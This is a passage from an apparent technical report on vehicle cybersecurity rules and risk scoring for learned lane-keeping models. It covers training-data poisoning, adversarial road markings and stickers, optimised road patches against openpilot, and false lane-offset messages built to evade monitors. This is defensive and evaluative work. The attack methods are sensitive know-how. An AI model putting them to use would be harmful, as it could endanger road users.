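Later work on R155 has not filled these gaps. In September 2026, GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, adopted a draft Supplement 4, according to the session record, *UN R155* (2026), from UNECE, the UN regional commission that hosts GRVA. The draft only clarifies which equipment the regulation covers. The aim is to exclude equipment that poses no cybersecurity risk, according to UNECE's record of the May session, also titled *UN R155* (2026). GRVA's parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, is to vote on the draft in March 2027.

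GRVA also adopted an amendment to the interpretation document, which explains how authorities should apply R155. The amendment concerns vehicles that another company converts after their original approval, such as a van turned into an ambulance. The other 2026 proposals listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* page deal mostly with such multi-stage vehicles and with separate approval of components. None of the titles mentions machine learning.

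The omission goes back to May 2023, when the UN cybersecurity experts responsible for the text renewed their terms of reference and left out artificial intelligence because they had not identified any work specific to it (UNECE, *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA*, 2023).

### Do the existing rules already cover it?

*Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) presented to GRVA the views of CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide. OICA's expert told the session that the existing UN vehicle regulations were still effective for machine learning as vehicles then used it.

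Serafino Abate of Volvo Cars explains the reasoning behind this in *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI regulation*. A manufacturer tests software before it goes on the road, whether a programmer or a learning algorithm produced it. It then monitors the vehicles, evaluates what it finds and sends out any changes through a controlled update process. The model stays fixed between updates. OICA had agreed the year before, in the discussion of UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that new versions of AI software relevant to type approval also need approval.

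The wording of R155 gives OICA considerable support. A carmaker could not justify ignoring adversarial road markings on the grounds that Annex 5 doesn't list them, because paragraph 7.3.3 also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk". There is also a case for keeping the list general, because manufacturers might have treated the machine-learning attacks known in 2020 as the complete set if the drafters had named them. Canada's expert argued in 2023 that technology-neutral requirements were still preferable.

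Other regulators at that session were less comfortable. The British expert said that systems developed with machine learning are difficult to test, and later said that provisions on training data were needed. The Japanese expert was concerned about what happens after deployment. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, but mentioned that the technology's results may not be repeatable. OICA's own expert called "poisoned data" a major issue still to be addressed, which seems inconsistent with a claim that nothing was missing.

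Freezing the model ensures that the tested version is the one on the road, but it does not make the test more thorough, and any backdoor in the model remains. OICA's statement also covered only machine learning "as currently used" in 2023, and end-to-end designs have since become the dominant approach in China.

In 2021, the year R155 took effect, Dede and colleagues made recommendations that went further than the regulation in a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Joint Research Centre. They advised the automotive sector to validate both models and data systematically throughout their life, because either could change or be manipulated after the first assessment. They also recommended security policies across the AI supply chain, security by design, plans for handling incidents and more expertise. At the time, they knew of attacks on AI in vehicles only from theory and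 controlled experiments.

R155 covers much of the organisational side of this advice through its requirements on suppliers, monitoring and response to attacks. Dede and colleagues themselves suggested complying with R155 to secure the supply chain. The regulation does not explicitly require validation of training data. It requires authorities to employ people skilled in cybersecurity and automotive risk assessment, while the 2021 recommendations also included having machine-learning specialists on the development team.

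But the recommendations cannot replace a rule, because they do not state how many poisoned examples a check must be able to find or what share of altered markings a model may misread. An authority could not refuse approval based on advice to validate "systematically". OICA interprets the law better, and the ENISA study is the better guide to what an engineer would need to examine, but neither gives an authority a criterion for failing a particular model.

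Under paragraph 5.1.3, an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not consider all the threats in Annex 5, which it can establish by comparing two lists. To refuse approval over "any other relevant risk", the authority first has to notice that a risk is missing. UNECE's *AI* (2025), a proposal by Britain and Germany for a working group on artificial intelligence, warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features. The World Forum set up the group in March 2025.

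The group's draft guidance of May 2026 lists data poisoning, black-box behaviour, lack of robustness and insufficient test coverage among the risks, according to document summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. OICA and CLEPA had contributed their own list of 14 risks in April. A draft from the same month says that current regulations may need evaluation where they concern testing and updating AI. This is more cautious than the industry's position in 2023, though the draft comes from the whole group and not only from industry.

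A finished document would give authorities something to compare a manufacturer's assessment with, even though it would not be legally binding. The document is not close to finished. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group missed its original one-year schedule and now has until June 2027. In September 2026, the United States objected to the version that most other members wanted to work from.

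Each approval authority decides what to ask the maker of a learned controller, but R155 requires it to share its assessment methods with the other authorities before it grants its first approval and whenever the methods change. The others have 14 days to comment, and if the authorities cannot agree, GRVA must settle on a common interpretation. Authorities could use this procedure to make checks on training data a normal part of approval without amending Annex 5.

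## ISO/SAE 21434 risk scoring applied to a learned lane-keeping controller

For the risk assessment that UN Regulation No. 155 requires, manufacturers usually use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of ISO/SAE 21434, which gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach et al., 2023) reports that most automotive companies use their own adaptation of TARA, and that keeping the results consistent within and between companies is a known problem. The risk value matters because a manufacturer may do nothing about a threat that scores low. It combines several estimates, and for a learned controller some of them are based on very little evidence.

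### From the item to the attack path

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts with the item, which ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines as the component or set of components that implements a vehicle function. Suppose the item is a lane-keeping function in which only perception is learned. A computer in the camera housing runs a trained model that estimates the lane offset, the car's distance from the middle of the lane. It sends the offset over the CAN bus to the driving computer, where conventional code calculates a steering angle. The car and its ratings below are invented.

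The team next lists the assets, which are objects of value whose confidentiality, integrity or availability may need protection. The lane-offset message, the steering request and the model's weights are easier to identify than the training images. ISO/SAE 21434 is written from the perspective of a single item in a vehicle, and external systems such as back-end servers can be considered but are outside its scope. A training cluster is also external to the vehicle, so a team could leave the images off the list in good faith, even though the model trained on them is part of the item.

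The team next describes damage scenarios, which are harms to road users. In the worst scenario here, the car leaves its lane at motorway speed and hits another vehicle. In a milder one, lane keeping switches itself off and the driver has to steer. The team rates each scenario's effect on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains that the safety rating has to follow ISO 26262. A motorway crash can kill people, so its safety impact is severe.

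A threat scenario states how an asset could lose one of its protected properties and so cause the damage, and an attack path gives the steps an attacker would take. The example has three threat scenarios:

- An attacker forges the lane-offset message, after getting in through the telematics unit and past the gateway.
- An attacker poisons the training images by contributing to a public dataset that the carmaker uses. The finished model then reports a wrong offset whenever a chosen trigger is in view.
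- An attacker alters a marking on a public road, and the model misreads it.

The altered marking is awkward to express in this form because it is unclear which asset has lost its integrity. The team would probably name the lane offset, because that value comes out wrong.

After rating each attack path's feasibility and determining the risk, the team chooses a treatment. It can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, or it can reduce the risk, share it with another party such as an insurer, or retain it. If the team shares a risk, or retains one based on an assumption, it records the reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which the manufacturer can monitor later.

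### How the standard rates feasibility

An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility, though the standard does not prescribe one. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares them. The simplest bases the rating only on where the attacker is. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

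Another method takes its formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which IT departments use to rank software flaws. It multiplies 8.22 by four weights, for the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user must act. An attack that requires physical access cannot score above 0.91, and scores up to 1.05 count as very low, so physical attacks always receive the lowest rating, however easy they are.

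Neither method has a category that clearly fits an altered road marking, because the attacker uses no network and never touches the car. A team that settled on "physical" would rate the attack's feasibility as very low without having considered the model.

The third method estimates the attack potential, which is the effort an attacker needs. The team adds up points for five factors. A higher total means more effort and therefore lower feasibility.

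| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

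A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The standard's example matrix combines feasibility with impact to give a risk value. For a severe impact, the value is 2 at very low feasibility, 3 at low, 4 at medium, and 5 at high. For a major impact, it rises from 1 to 4 over the same range. For a negligible impact, it is always 1.

The scores rise in uneven steps. Elapsed time covers finding a vulnerability as well as developing and carrying out the attack, and estimating it at two months instead of one adds 13 points. That increase alone can lower the attack's feasibility rating from high to low.

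### Three attacks with numbers

The points below are illustrative. They assume that the attacker starts from outside the car and has to find the way in.

| Factor | Forged lane-offset message | Poisoned training images | Altered road marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17: months to find a route to the bus | 4: weeks to prepare images | 4: weeks of trials |
| Expertise | 6: expert | 6: expert | 3: proficient |
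| Knowledge | 0: message formats are public | 3: some knowledge of the carmaker's data | 0: attacker studies a car of the same type |
| Window | 0: car is always online | 4: dataset accepts contributions at times | 1: public road |
| Equipment | 0: laptop | 0: laptop | 0: paint or tape |
| Sum | 23 | 17 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

On these numbers, the carmaker should worry most about the road marking, but each result depends on assumptions that another competent team might not share.

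If someone publishes a working method of reaching the bus, an attacker who follows it may need only a week (1 point) and proficient skills (3 points). The forged message then scores 4 instead of 23, which raises its feasibility to high and its risk value from 3 to 5. Breier and Hou found the same effect for attacks on automotive hardware. In one of their examples, an electromagnetic pulse makes a chip skip a security check. This attack scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a later attacker who copies it and owns the car. With other assumptions about the later attacker's access, it scores 15 or 21, so the same attack can receive any of the four feasibility ratings.

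For the poisoned images, suppose the carmaker uses only pictures from its own test cars and keeps the details confidential. Knowledge then scores 7 points and window of opportunity 10, which brings the total to 27. The feasibility rating falls to very low and the risk value to 2. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce only risks with a value of 3 or higher. The TARA would therefore give a carmaker with that threshold no reason to check the training images.

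The altered marking could also be harder to exploit than the table's ratings imply. If the attacker needs confidential design data about the model and expert skills to use it, the sum is 18, the feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4.

The car's design changes the list of attacks as well as their scores. With an end-to-end model, the bus may carry no lane-offset message to forge. The poisoned images and the altered marking remain, and only their scores depend on how a trained model behaves.

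### Evidence and guesswork in the scores

The severe impact rating is well founded because a crash at 100 km/h can kill. Part of the score for the forged message is also well founded, because the CAN bus has no built-in way to check a sender, and enthusiasts and researchers have already decoded the messages of many cars. The months needed to find a route to the bus are an estimate, but the carmaker can test it by paying skilled outsiders to try to break in. If they fail after three months, the carmaker has some evidence of the effort required, but it still doesn't know how a different team would do.

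Researchers have misled a production car's lane keeping with small marks on the road surface, so an attack using altered markings is possible in principle. The number of weeks it would take against this particular model is unknown until someone tries. A result from one version of the model may not apply to the next, because retraining changes the weights.

The score for the poisoned images is mostly guesswork. Researchers have planted backdoors in driving models in experiments, but the score depends on how easily an outsider can get images into this carmaker's training set and keep them there. The carmaker could test this by submitting harmless marked images through the same channels and counting how many survive its filters. This would replace the guess about the window of opportunity with a measurement, but it would not show how many poisoned images it takes to plant a backdoor.

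The five factors also measure the effort an attack takes but not how often it succeeds. An attack on a road marking might work on only 1 percent of passes, because light, speed and the car's position vary. If 2,000 cars with the model pass the marking in a day, about 20 would misread it. A team could account for the low success rate by increasing the elapsed time in the score, but that makes little sense when the attacker can leave the marking in place and do nothing more.

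Breier and Hou propose a rule for hardware that would help here. They treat a low feasibility rating as a claim that the component resists attack, and they don't accept that claim without evidence. Under this rule, the carmaker in the example could not lower the risk of poisoned images to 2 merely by assuming that its data collection is hard to infiltrate. But Breier and Hou wrote the rule for physical attacks on chips and explicitly exclude supply-chain manipulation and the deception of sensors, so applying it to a trained model extends their method.

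### One model in a whole fleet

None of the numbers in the example depends on how many cars run the model. The risk value is 4 whether the carmaker installs the poisoned version in one car or 500,000. The standard defines a damage scenario as an adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function, and one fatal crash is enough for the highest impact rating, severe, so a thousand crashes would get the same rating.

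An older method from EVITA, a research project on protecting in-vehicle networks, did distinguish between harm to one vehicle and harm to several. It rated safety from 0 to 4. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, life-threatening or fatal injuries scored 3 if they affected one vehicle and 4 if they affected several, while severe but survivable injuries scored 2 and 3 respectively. ISO/SAE 21434 lets manufacturers add their own impact categories if they justify them, so a carmaker could restore a similar distinction, but the standard does not require it.

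Sharing one model across all cars of a type makes an attack more feasible, because an attacker can buy one car and study its model without any time limit. Breier and Hou give such an attacker 0 points for the window of opportunity. The score can therefore reflect that a shared model makes preparation easier, but not that it multiplies the harm.

Their own answer is a separate property called leverage. Leverage is local if the attack affects only the unit under attack, and extended if the attacker gains something that other units share or defeats a check that the unit's other protections depend on. For a severe impact with local leverage, they accept a summary of the supplier's own evaluation, but with extended leverage they require test results that the TARA team can review.

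The distinction between local and extended attacks seems sensible for trained models too. The forged message is local if the attacker breaks into one car at a time, and extended if the attacker goes through the manufacturer's server. The poisoned model is clearly extended. A marking affects only the cars that drive past it, but copies of it might work in other places because every car runs the same weights. Under a rule of this kind, the carmaker would have to test for poisoning even if it considered the attack difficult.

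### A joint analysis of hazards and threats

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) with the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. It applies them to the deep neural networks an automated car uses for perception, a type of model found in most camera systems. The hazard analysis covers how severe an accident would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. The TARA covers impact and feasibility. Both analyses start from the same description of the system.

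Their system takes camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled map of the scene, to the planning software. They examined five known limitations of neural networks. A network may fail on scenes unlike its training data (generalisation) or need too much computing power to respond in time (efficiency). People may be unable to trace why it produced an output (explainability). It may report things that cannot exist, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air (plausibility), or a small change to the image may alter its output (robustness). The table gives their TARA ratings for these limitations.

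| Limitation | Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An unfamiliar object makes the model fail | Medium | High |
| Generalisation | Data unlike the training data prevents detection | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | Rapid scene changes slow perception down | Medium | Medium |
| Efficiency | Late output affects planning | Low | Low |
| Explainability | A manipulated input causes an error that is hard to trace | Medium | Medium |
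| Plausibility | An object that makes no sense leads to a wrong decision | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | A crafted object adds noise to the sensor data | Medium | High |
| Robustness | Manipulated images poison the training data | High | High |
| Robustness | A sticker makes a vehicle look like an empty road | Medium | High |

Joint analysis is useful because it identifies the same weakness as both a hazard and a threat. A network that fails on unfamiliar objects may encounter one by chance, or an attacker may place one in front of the car to cause the failure. The safety and security analyses can rate the same weakness differently. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, since an attacker can provoke them deliberately.

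For most of the threats, the recommended treatment is to reduce the risk, for example by training the network on adversarial inputs, monitoring the integrity of the dataset or checking whether an output is physically possible. Only the risk from late output is accepted, with monitoring.

The ratings are hard to check. The study's only justification for rating the feasibility of poisoning as high is that injection is easy. That may be true of a public dataset, but it is doubtful for images that a carmaker collects and stores itself. The study uses the labels high, medium and low and assigns no attack-potential points, so a reader cannot see which assumption would change the result. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or validation by several experts, and that they considered only camera perception.

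The choice of assets also shows how much depends on the team doing the analysis. The team identified six assets, including the pipeline for updating and training the model, but excluded the pipeline because the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect it. The analysis still included poisoned training images as a threat to the network's behaviour. Another team that excluded the pipeline and considered only the finished network might have missed that threat.

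The hazard ratings are based on automation at Level 3 or above, where the driver need not watch the road all the time. An attack on robustness was rated hard to control partly because Level 4 has no driver as a fallback. The ratings do not apply directly to the supervised systems now on sale, where a driver may take the wheel in time.

### Attacks that monitors do not detect

Of the three example attacks, only the forged lane-offset message has detailed measurements of both its physical effect and its chance of detection. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, Qazi Mairaj ud din and Qadeer Ahmed (2026) simulated a lane-keeping system that received false lane offsets during a lane change. The false offsets made the car appear to be following the planned path while it moved up to 1.25 metres away. The limit for staying in the lane was 0.9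 metres, and the car was beyond it for 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds.

Seven monitors checked for an attack. Five were models trained to recognize normal messages, one compared each measurement with the control software's expected value, and one checked that messages were still arriving. Ud din and Ahmed set each monitor's threshold so that it would raise an alarm 1 percent of the time during normal driving. During the attack, no monitor raised an alarm more than 2.4 percent of the time.

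The attack had two versions. In the first, the attacker knew the vehicle's dynamics and the settings of its control software. In the second, the attacker lacked this information and used only recorded messages. The two versions produced almost identical results but had different attack-potential scores. The first scored 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 7 for confidential knowledge and 4 for the window of opportunity, a total of 21. The second scored 1, 3, 0 and 4, a total of 8. The lower score raised feasibility from low to high and the risk value from 3 to 5.

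Only 7 of the 13 points come from knowledge of the item. The other 6 reflect a reasonable judgement that the attack without a system model also takes less time and skill. More importantly, the score of 8 applies only if the attacker can already read and overwrite messages on the bus, whereas the illustrative score of 23 for a forged message includes finding a remote way in. The two scores are compatible because their attack paths begin at different points, so a team has to state where its path begins before anyone can compare its rating with another.

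The study then compared this attack with cruder ones that a monitor easily detects.

| Attack | Points | Risk value | Highest alarm rate | Detection-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data, no system model | 8 | 5 | 2.4% | 4.91 |
| False data, full system model | 21 | 3 | 2.2% | 2.96 |
| Old messages replayed | 8 | 5 | 79.2% | 1.83 |
| Offset frozen at one value | 1 | 5 | 66.2% | 2.35 |
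| Random values | 1 | 5 | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| Messages blocked | 1 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

Five of the six attacks have the maximum risk value of 5, although the monitors catch four of those and miss one. The standard's five feasibility factors have no term for detection. To add one, ud din and Ahmed start from another example in the standard, the formula R = 1 + I × F, where I is a number for impact and F a number for feasibility. They multiply the second part by an evasion factor E:

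R = 1 + I × F × E

The proposed risk score accounts for detection and is not part of ISO/SAE 21434. It is 1 + I × F × E, where I is impact, F is attack feasibility, and E is 1 minus the highest alarm rate of any monitor. For a severe impact and high feasibility, I × F is 4. The replayed messages cause alarms up to 79.2 percent of the time, so E is 0.208 and the score is 1 + 4 × 0.208, or 1.83. If no monitor detected the attack, E would be 1 and the score would be 5.

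The score ranks the undetected attack highest, as intended, but it is too low for attacks that trigger an alarm. Blocking the messages gets the lowest possible score, 1.00, because a monitor detects it immediately. In the simulation, the car still went 1.02 metres off its path and spent about a second outside the lane. An alarm reduces the danger only if the car then responds safely, and the formula has no term for that either.

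The simulation took 1,000 samples a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means about ten false alarms every second. No carmaker could hand control back to the driver each time. A practical monitor would have to count alarms over a longer period, which might let it distinguish an alarm rate of 2.4 percent from one of 1 percent. The study reports rates only for individual samples, so it does not show whether this would work.

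The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kilograms and travelled at 20 km/h, and the results are averages of three runs, so they don't indicate how far a production car would move on a motorway. But the argument about scoring depends only on whether two attacks can have the same impact and feasibility while one is far easier to detect, which is plausible for any vehicle.

The weakness also affects conventional controllers, such as the lane-keeping controller in the simulation, where the learned components were five of the monitors. The attack would probably look much the same if a trained model produced the lane offset, because the attacker replaces the message after the model has sent it.

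Monitors of this kind have even less evidence of the altered marking or the poisoned images, because neither attack involves a forged message. If no monitor checks the model's output against something independent, E stays close to 1 and the new score barely differs from the old one.

### Ratings that go out of date

R155 requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current, but Grimm and colleagues point out that ISO/SAE 21434 is not explicit about how to do so. The standard applies the TARA during item design and mentions later updates to the threat scenarios only in a side note. Grimm and colleagues propose a continual process in which the team revises the feasibility of any attack path that uses a newly discovered weakness. If no known path uses the weakness, the team has overlooked a threat and must add it.

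Retraining a learned controller is another reason to revise the ratings, because the new weights can change which road markings are dangerous even when no component, connection or line of code has changed. A process that waits for reported weaknesses would not detect this, so the team would have to repeat its trials with every retrained model.

AI systems that supply expertise could make feasibility ratings outdated sooner, although this is an inference that none of these studies tested. If such a system let a merely proficient attacker find a route to the bus in a month, the forged message's score would drop from 17 to 4 for time and from 6 to 3 for expertise. The total would drop from 23 to 7 and the risk value would rise from 3 to 5, with no change to the car. There is some evidence that AI can do part of this work. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*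 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from language models that draws up attack paths and rates their feasibility. In four automotive projects, it identified 11 paths that penetration testers then confirmed, and it outperformed human experts at generating attack trees, the diagrams of possible routes to a target. But the system is for defenders and works from detailed descriptions of the vehicle's components, which an outsider would usually have to obtain first. If expert help became available to everyone, the expertise factor would no longer separate hard attacks from easy ones, and the ratings would depend mainly on access, secret knowledge and equipment.

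### Assurance levels and ISO/SAE PAS 8475

A TARA determines which risks to reduce, but not how thoroughly engineers should check that those risks have been reduced. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 addresses this with four cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). A more detailed document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, has been in preparation since November 2022. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) expected it in the first quarter of 2026. In *Road vehicles* (2026), the German standards institute, DIN, still lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou describe the document as under publication.

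Lightman, who co-chairs the group writing the draft, reports in *Overview of PAS 8475* (2025) that it reduces the four levels to three, named Basic, Intermediate and Advanced. A level should depend on stable facts about the design rather than on risk, which can change after the engineers have finished their work. The manufacturer therefore derives the level from the impact and the attack vector, which records whether the attacker comes over a network or needs to be closer. This avoids much of the guesswork about how many months and what skills an attack would take.

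The manufacturer sets a cybersecurity assurance level for each cybersecurity goal, such as preventing forgery of the lane offset, and the detailed requirements under that goal inherit the level. Wooderson (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* that if an ECU has to meet several requirements, its developers work to the highest level among them. A higher level requires more kinds of checks and more depth in each, and can also require a more independent assessor. Under a proposal Wooderson presents, the lowest level would need no assessment. At the middle level, the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the developers. At the highest level, the assessor would have to be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

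The cybersecurity assurance level depends partly on the attack vector, so the difficulty of classifying the road marking arises again. In the annex to the 2021 standard, a severe impact combined with a physical attack vector leads only to the second of four levels. A team that classified the marking as a physical attack would therefore require less rigour for the attack with the highest risk value in the example. In practice, the rule that the highest level applies may prevent this, because the same ECU also has to resist network attacks.

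More rigour helps only if the checks suit the software. Wooderson's examples from the draft include penetration testing, static code analysis and fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. For more depth, engineers can divide inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups the software should treat alike, and test one member of each. They can also test values on either side of a boundary, such as the slip limit of the anti-lock brake. But nobody, including an independent assessor at the highest level, knows in advance which road scenes a trained model treats alike or where the boundary between them lies.

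The draft also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack should have once the protective measures are in place. Lightman gives the example of a carmaker that buys a component to sit behind a secure gateway. The carmaker tells the supplier that attacks through the component's communication path must be rated no higher than medium feasibility, without having to reveal the rest of the car's design. Both she and Wooderson expected this part to be an informative annex, which is guidance rather than a requirement.

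For the forged lane offset, a supplier could meet such a target by adding a cryptographic code to the message. An attacker would then need the key, and the team can estimate how much effort extracting it would take. A supplier of a lane-detection model could receive the same target for altered road markings. It might retrain the model on thousands of altered markings and report that the error rate has fallen from, say, 30 percent to 2 percent. The point table doesn't show how to convert that improvement into additional weeks or skills for the attacker, so the carmaker and the supplier would have to agree on a conversion.

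## Tesla Autopilot in 2019 and attacks through the camera since

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which describes two ways of steering a Tesla against its driver's wishes. The researchers took over the driving computer in one test and stuck a few small markings on the road in the other. Both tests used a Model S 75 with version 2018.6.1 of the software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The results are historical, since Tesla has fixed the flaw in the computer and moved to an end-to-end model. The two attacks are still worth comparing because the same team tested both on the same car.

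### Two routes to the same steering motor

In 2018, the lab had demonstrated a chain of software flaws that gave access to a Tesla's driving computer through the car's Wi-Fi or mobile connection. For the 2019 report, it used full control of that computer to reach the steering. The computer sent the desired angle to a gateway chip, which forwarded it to the power steering. Injecting forged messages did not work, because the messages had a counter, a timestamp and a checksum, and the system had a redundant second CAN connection. The researchers instead altered the program that composed the genuine message, and could then steer the car with a game controller.

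In the Jeep, Miller and Valasek had to silence the parking assistant because its genuine messages contradicted their forged ones. The Tencent team faced no such conflict because it controlled the ECU that sent the genuine request.

The researchers could steer the car without restriction when it was parked or driving fast with adaptive cruise control on. Just after a shift from reverse to drive, they could steer it only at about 8 km/h, apparently because the computer treated the car as if it were parking itself.

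Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before Tencent Keen Security Lab reported this research. The lab also says a software update fixed the flaw it had used on the test car, but it differs from Tesla on the dates and names version 2018.24 as the fix.

For the other attack, the researchers first tried to make a lane line disappear from the model's output. On the road, this worked only with patches so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them. They concluded that lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained the model on many broken and half-covered lines.

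The team then tested whether a model that was so good at recognising poor lane lines would also detect a line that was hardly there. Adding three small squares to a camera image made the model detect a lane line with high confidence. The team also placed small stickers in an intersection on a real road. With the lane-keeping function, Autosteer, switched on, the car followed the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane on the far side.

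This test did not require a break-in, although the team had used its access to the computer to study the model. The report gives no success rate or number of trials, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's response to this test. Tesla called the test "not a real-world concern" because the driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should be ready to do so. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly commended the lab's work, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019).

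The break-in depended on a software mistake that Tesla could find and remove, but the stickers worked even though the software ran correctly. The camera image was also genuine, so message authentication of the kind UN Regulation No. 155 lists would not have helped. The lab suggested that the car should recognise that the false lane led into oncoming traffic and ignore it.

### How a search finds an adversarial input

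The lab's researchers chose the stickers partly by reasoning about the model. Most later attacks come from an optimisation, in which a computer searches for the change to the input that does the most damage within a set limit. If x is the camera image, θ the model's weights, f(x, θ) its output and δ the change to the image, the search is to

maximise D(f(x + δ, θ), f(x, θ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D measures how far the output has moved, for example in metres of lane offset. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows, perhaps because a bigger change would be noticeable.

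A small change to each number in an image can have a large combined effect because an image contains so many numbers. In an invented example, changing any one of an image's 3.7 million numbers by one brightness step moves the model's lane offset 0.0000002 metres left or right. If all the numbers change by one step at random, most of the effects cancel out and the offset typically moves by about 0.4 millimetres. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, the offset moves by about 0.74 metres. A real model is not a simple sum, but it behaves roughly like one for very small changes. A tester who adds random noise to images is therefore very unlikely to find what an attacker finds by searching.

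In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate the best direction in which to change all the input numbers at once, change them slightly and repeat. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs, and tries many variations to see which ones change the output most.

Tencent Keen Security Lab made a black-box attack on the model that switched on the Tesla's windscreen wipers. The model scored each image from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of rain. The team tested groups of 50 noise patterns on the car's own computer and raised the score of one dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, with changes a person could hardly see. Each test took at least a second, which ruled out slower search methods.

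An attacker using paint or a printed patch cannot change every pixel, so the limits on a physical attack are usually the patch's area and colours. The patch must also work from every distance and angle as the car approaches.

### The road patch on openpilot

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) used optimisation to attack openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, but mainly tested a lane model released in December 2019, so these numbers are also dated. They placed a patch on the road with a grey pattern that resembled dirt and left the real lane lines visible.

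openpilot limits how quickly the steering angle can change. At 72 km/h, misleading the model in a single image moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to mislead it in one image after another, while each steering movement changes what the camera records next. For every version of the patch, the researchers simulated the car's path and shifted and rotated recorded images to match its new position. They then used these images to improve the patch.

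The researchers maximised the bend in the path that openpilot planned between the detected lane lines. They could not maximise the steering angle directly, because the conventional control code that runs after the lane model does not allow the necessary calculation.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the whole system, for instance from buying the same car and studying it. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances take a typical car out of its lane, and 2.5 seconds is a common estimate of drivers' average reaction time to a hazard. The researchers tested attacks to the left and to the right on 40 recorded stretches of driving, for a total of 80 scenarios. Between 97.5 and 100 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern was, and they took about 0.9 seconds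 on average.

The comparison with simpler attacks shows how much the optimisation contributed:

| Attack | Success with a 12-metre patch area | Success with a 36-metre patch area |
|---|---|---|
| Patch optimised along the car's changing path | 66.25% | 100% |
| Patch optimised for a single image | 0% | 50% |
| Straight white lines | 2.5% | 53.75% |

The white lines are a stronger version of the Tencent stickers. Sato and colleagues tested them on roads with real lane lines. Short false lines had almost no effect there, so the 2019 attack probably depended on the lack of lane lines in the intersection.

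All of these results come from recorded images with the patch added digitally. The researchers had no private test track and never drove a car over a full-size patch, but they tested parts of the attack separately.

To test whether a printed patch would work, researchers built a 1:12 scale road and pointed openpilot's own camera at it. The software requested 24.5 degrees of steering to the left with the patch and 0.9 degrees to the right without it. Under 12 lighting conditions, the request stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time from all 18 starting positions.

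Finally, the researchers drove a real Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h and fed the false lane positions directly into openpilot. The car hit cardboard boxes next to its lane in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. This is good evidence of what the car does once the lane model is wrong, but the Camry's camera never recorded a patch. The tests with the printed road and the simulator make it likely that the whole attack would work on this version of openpilot, but they don't prove it.

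### From the model's output to the car's path

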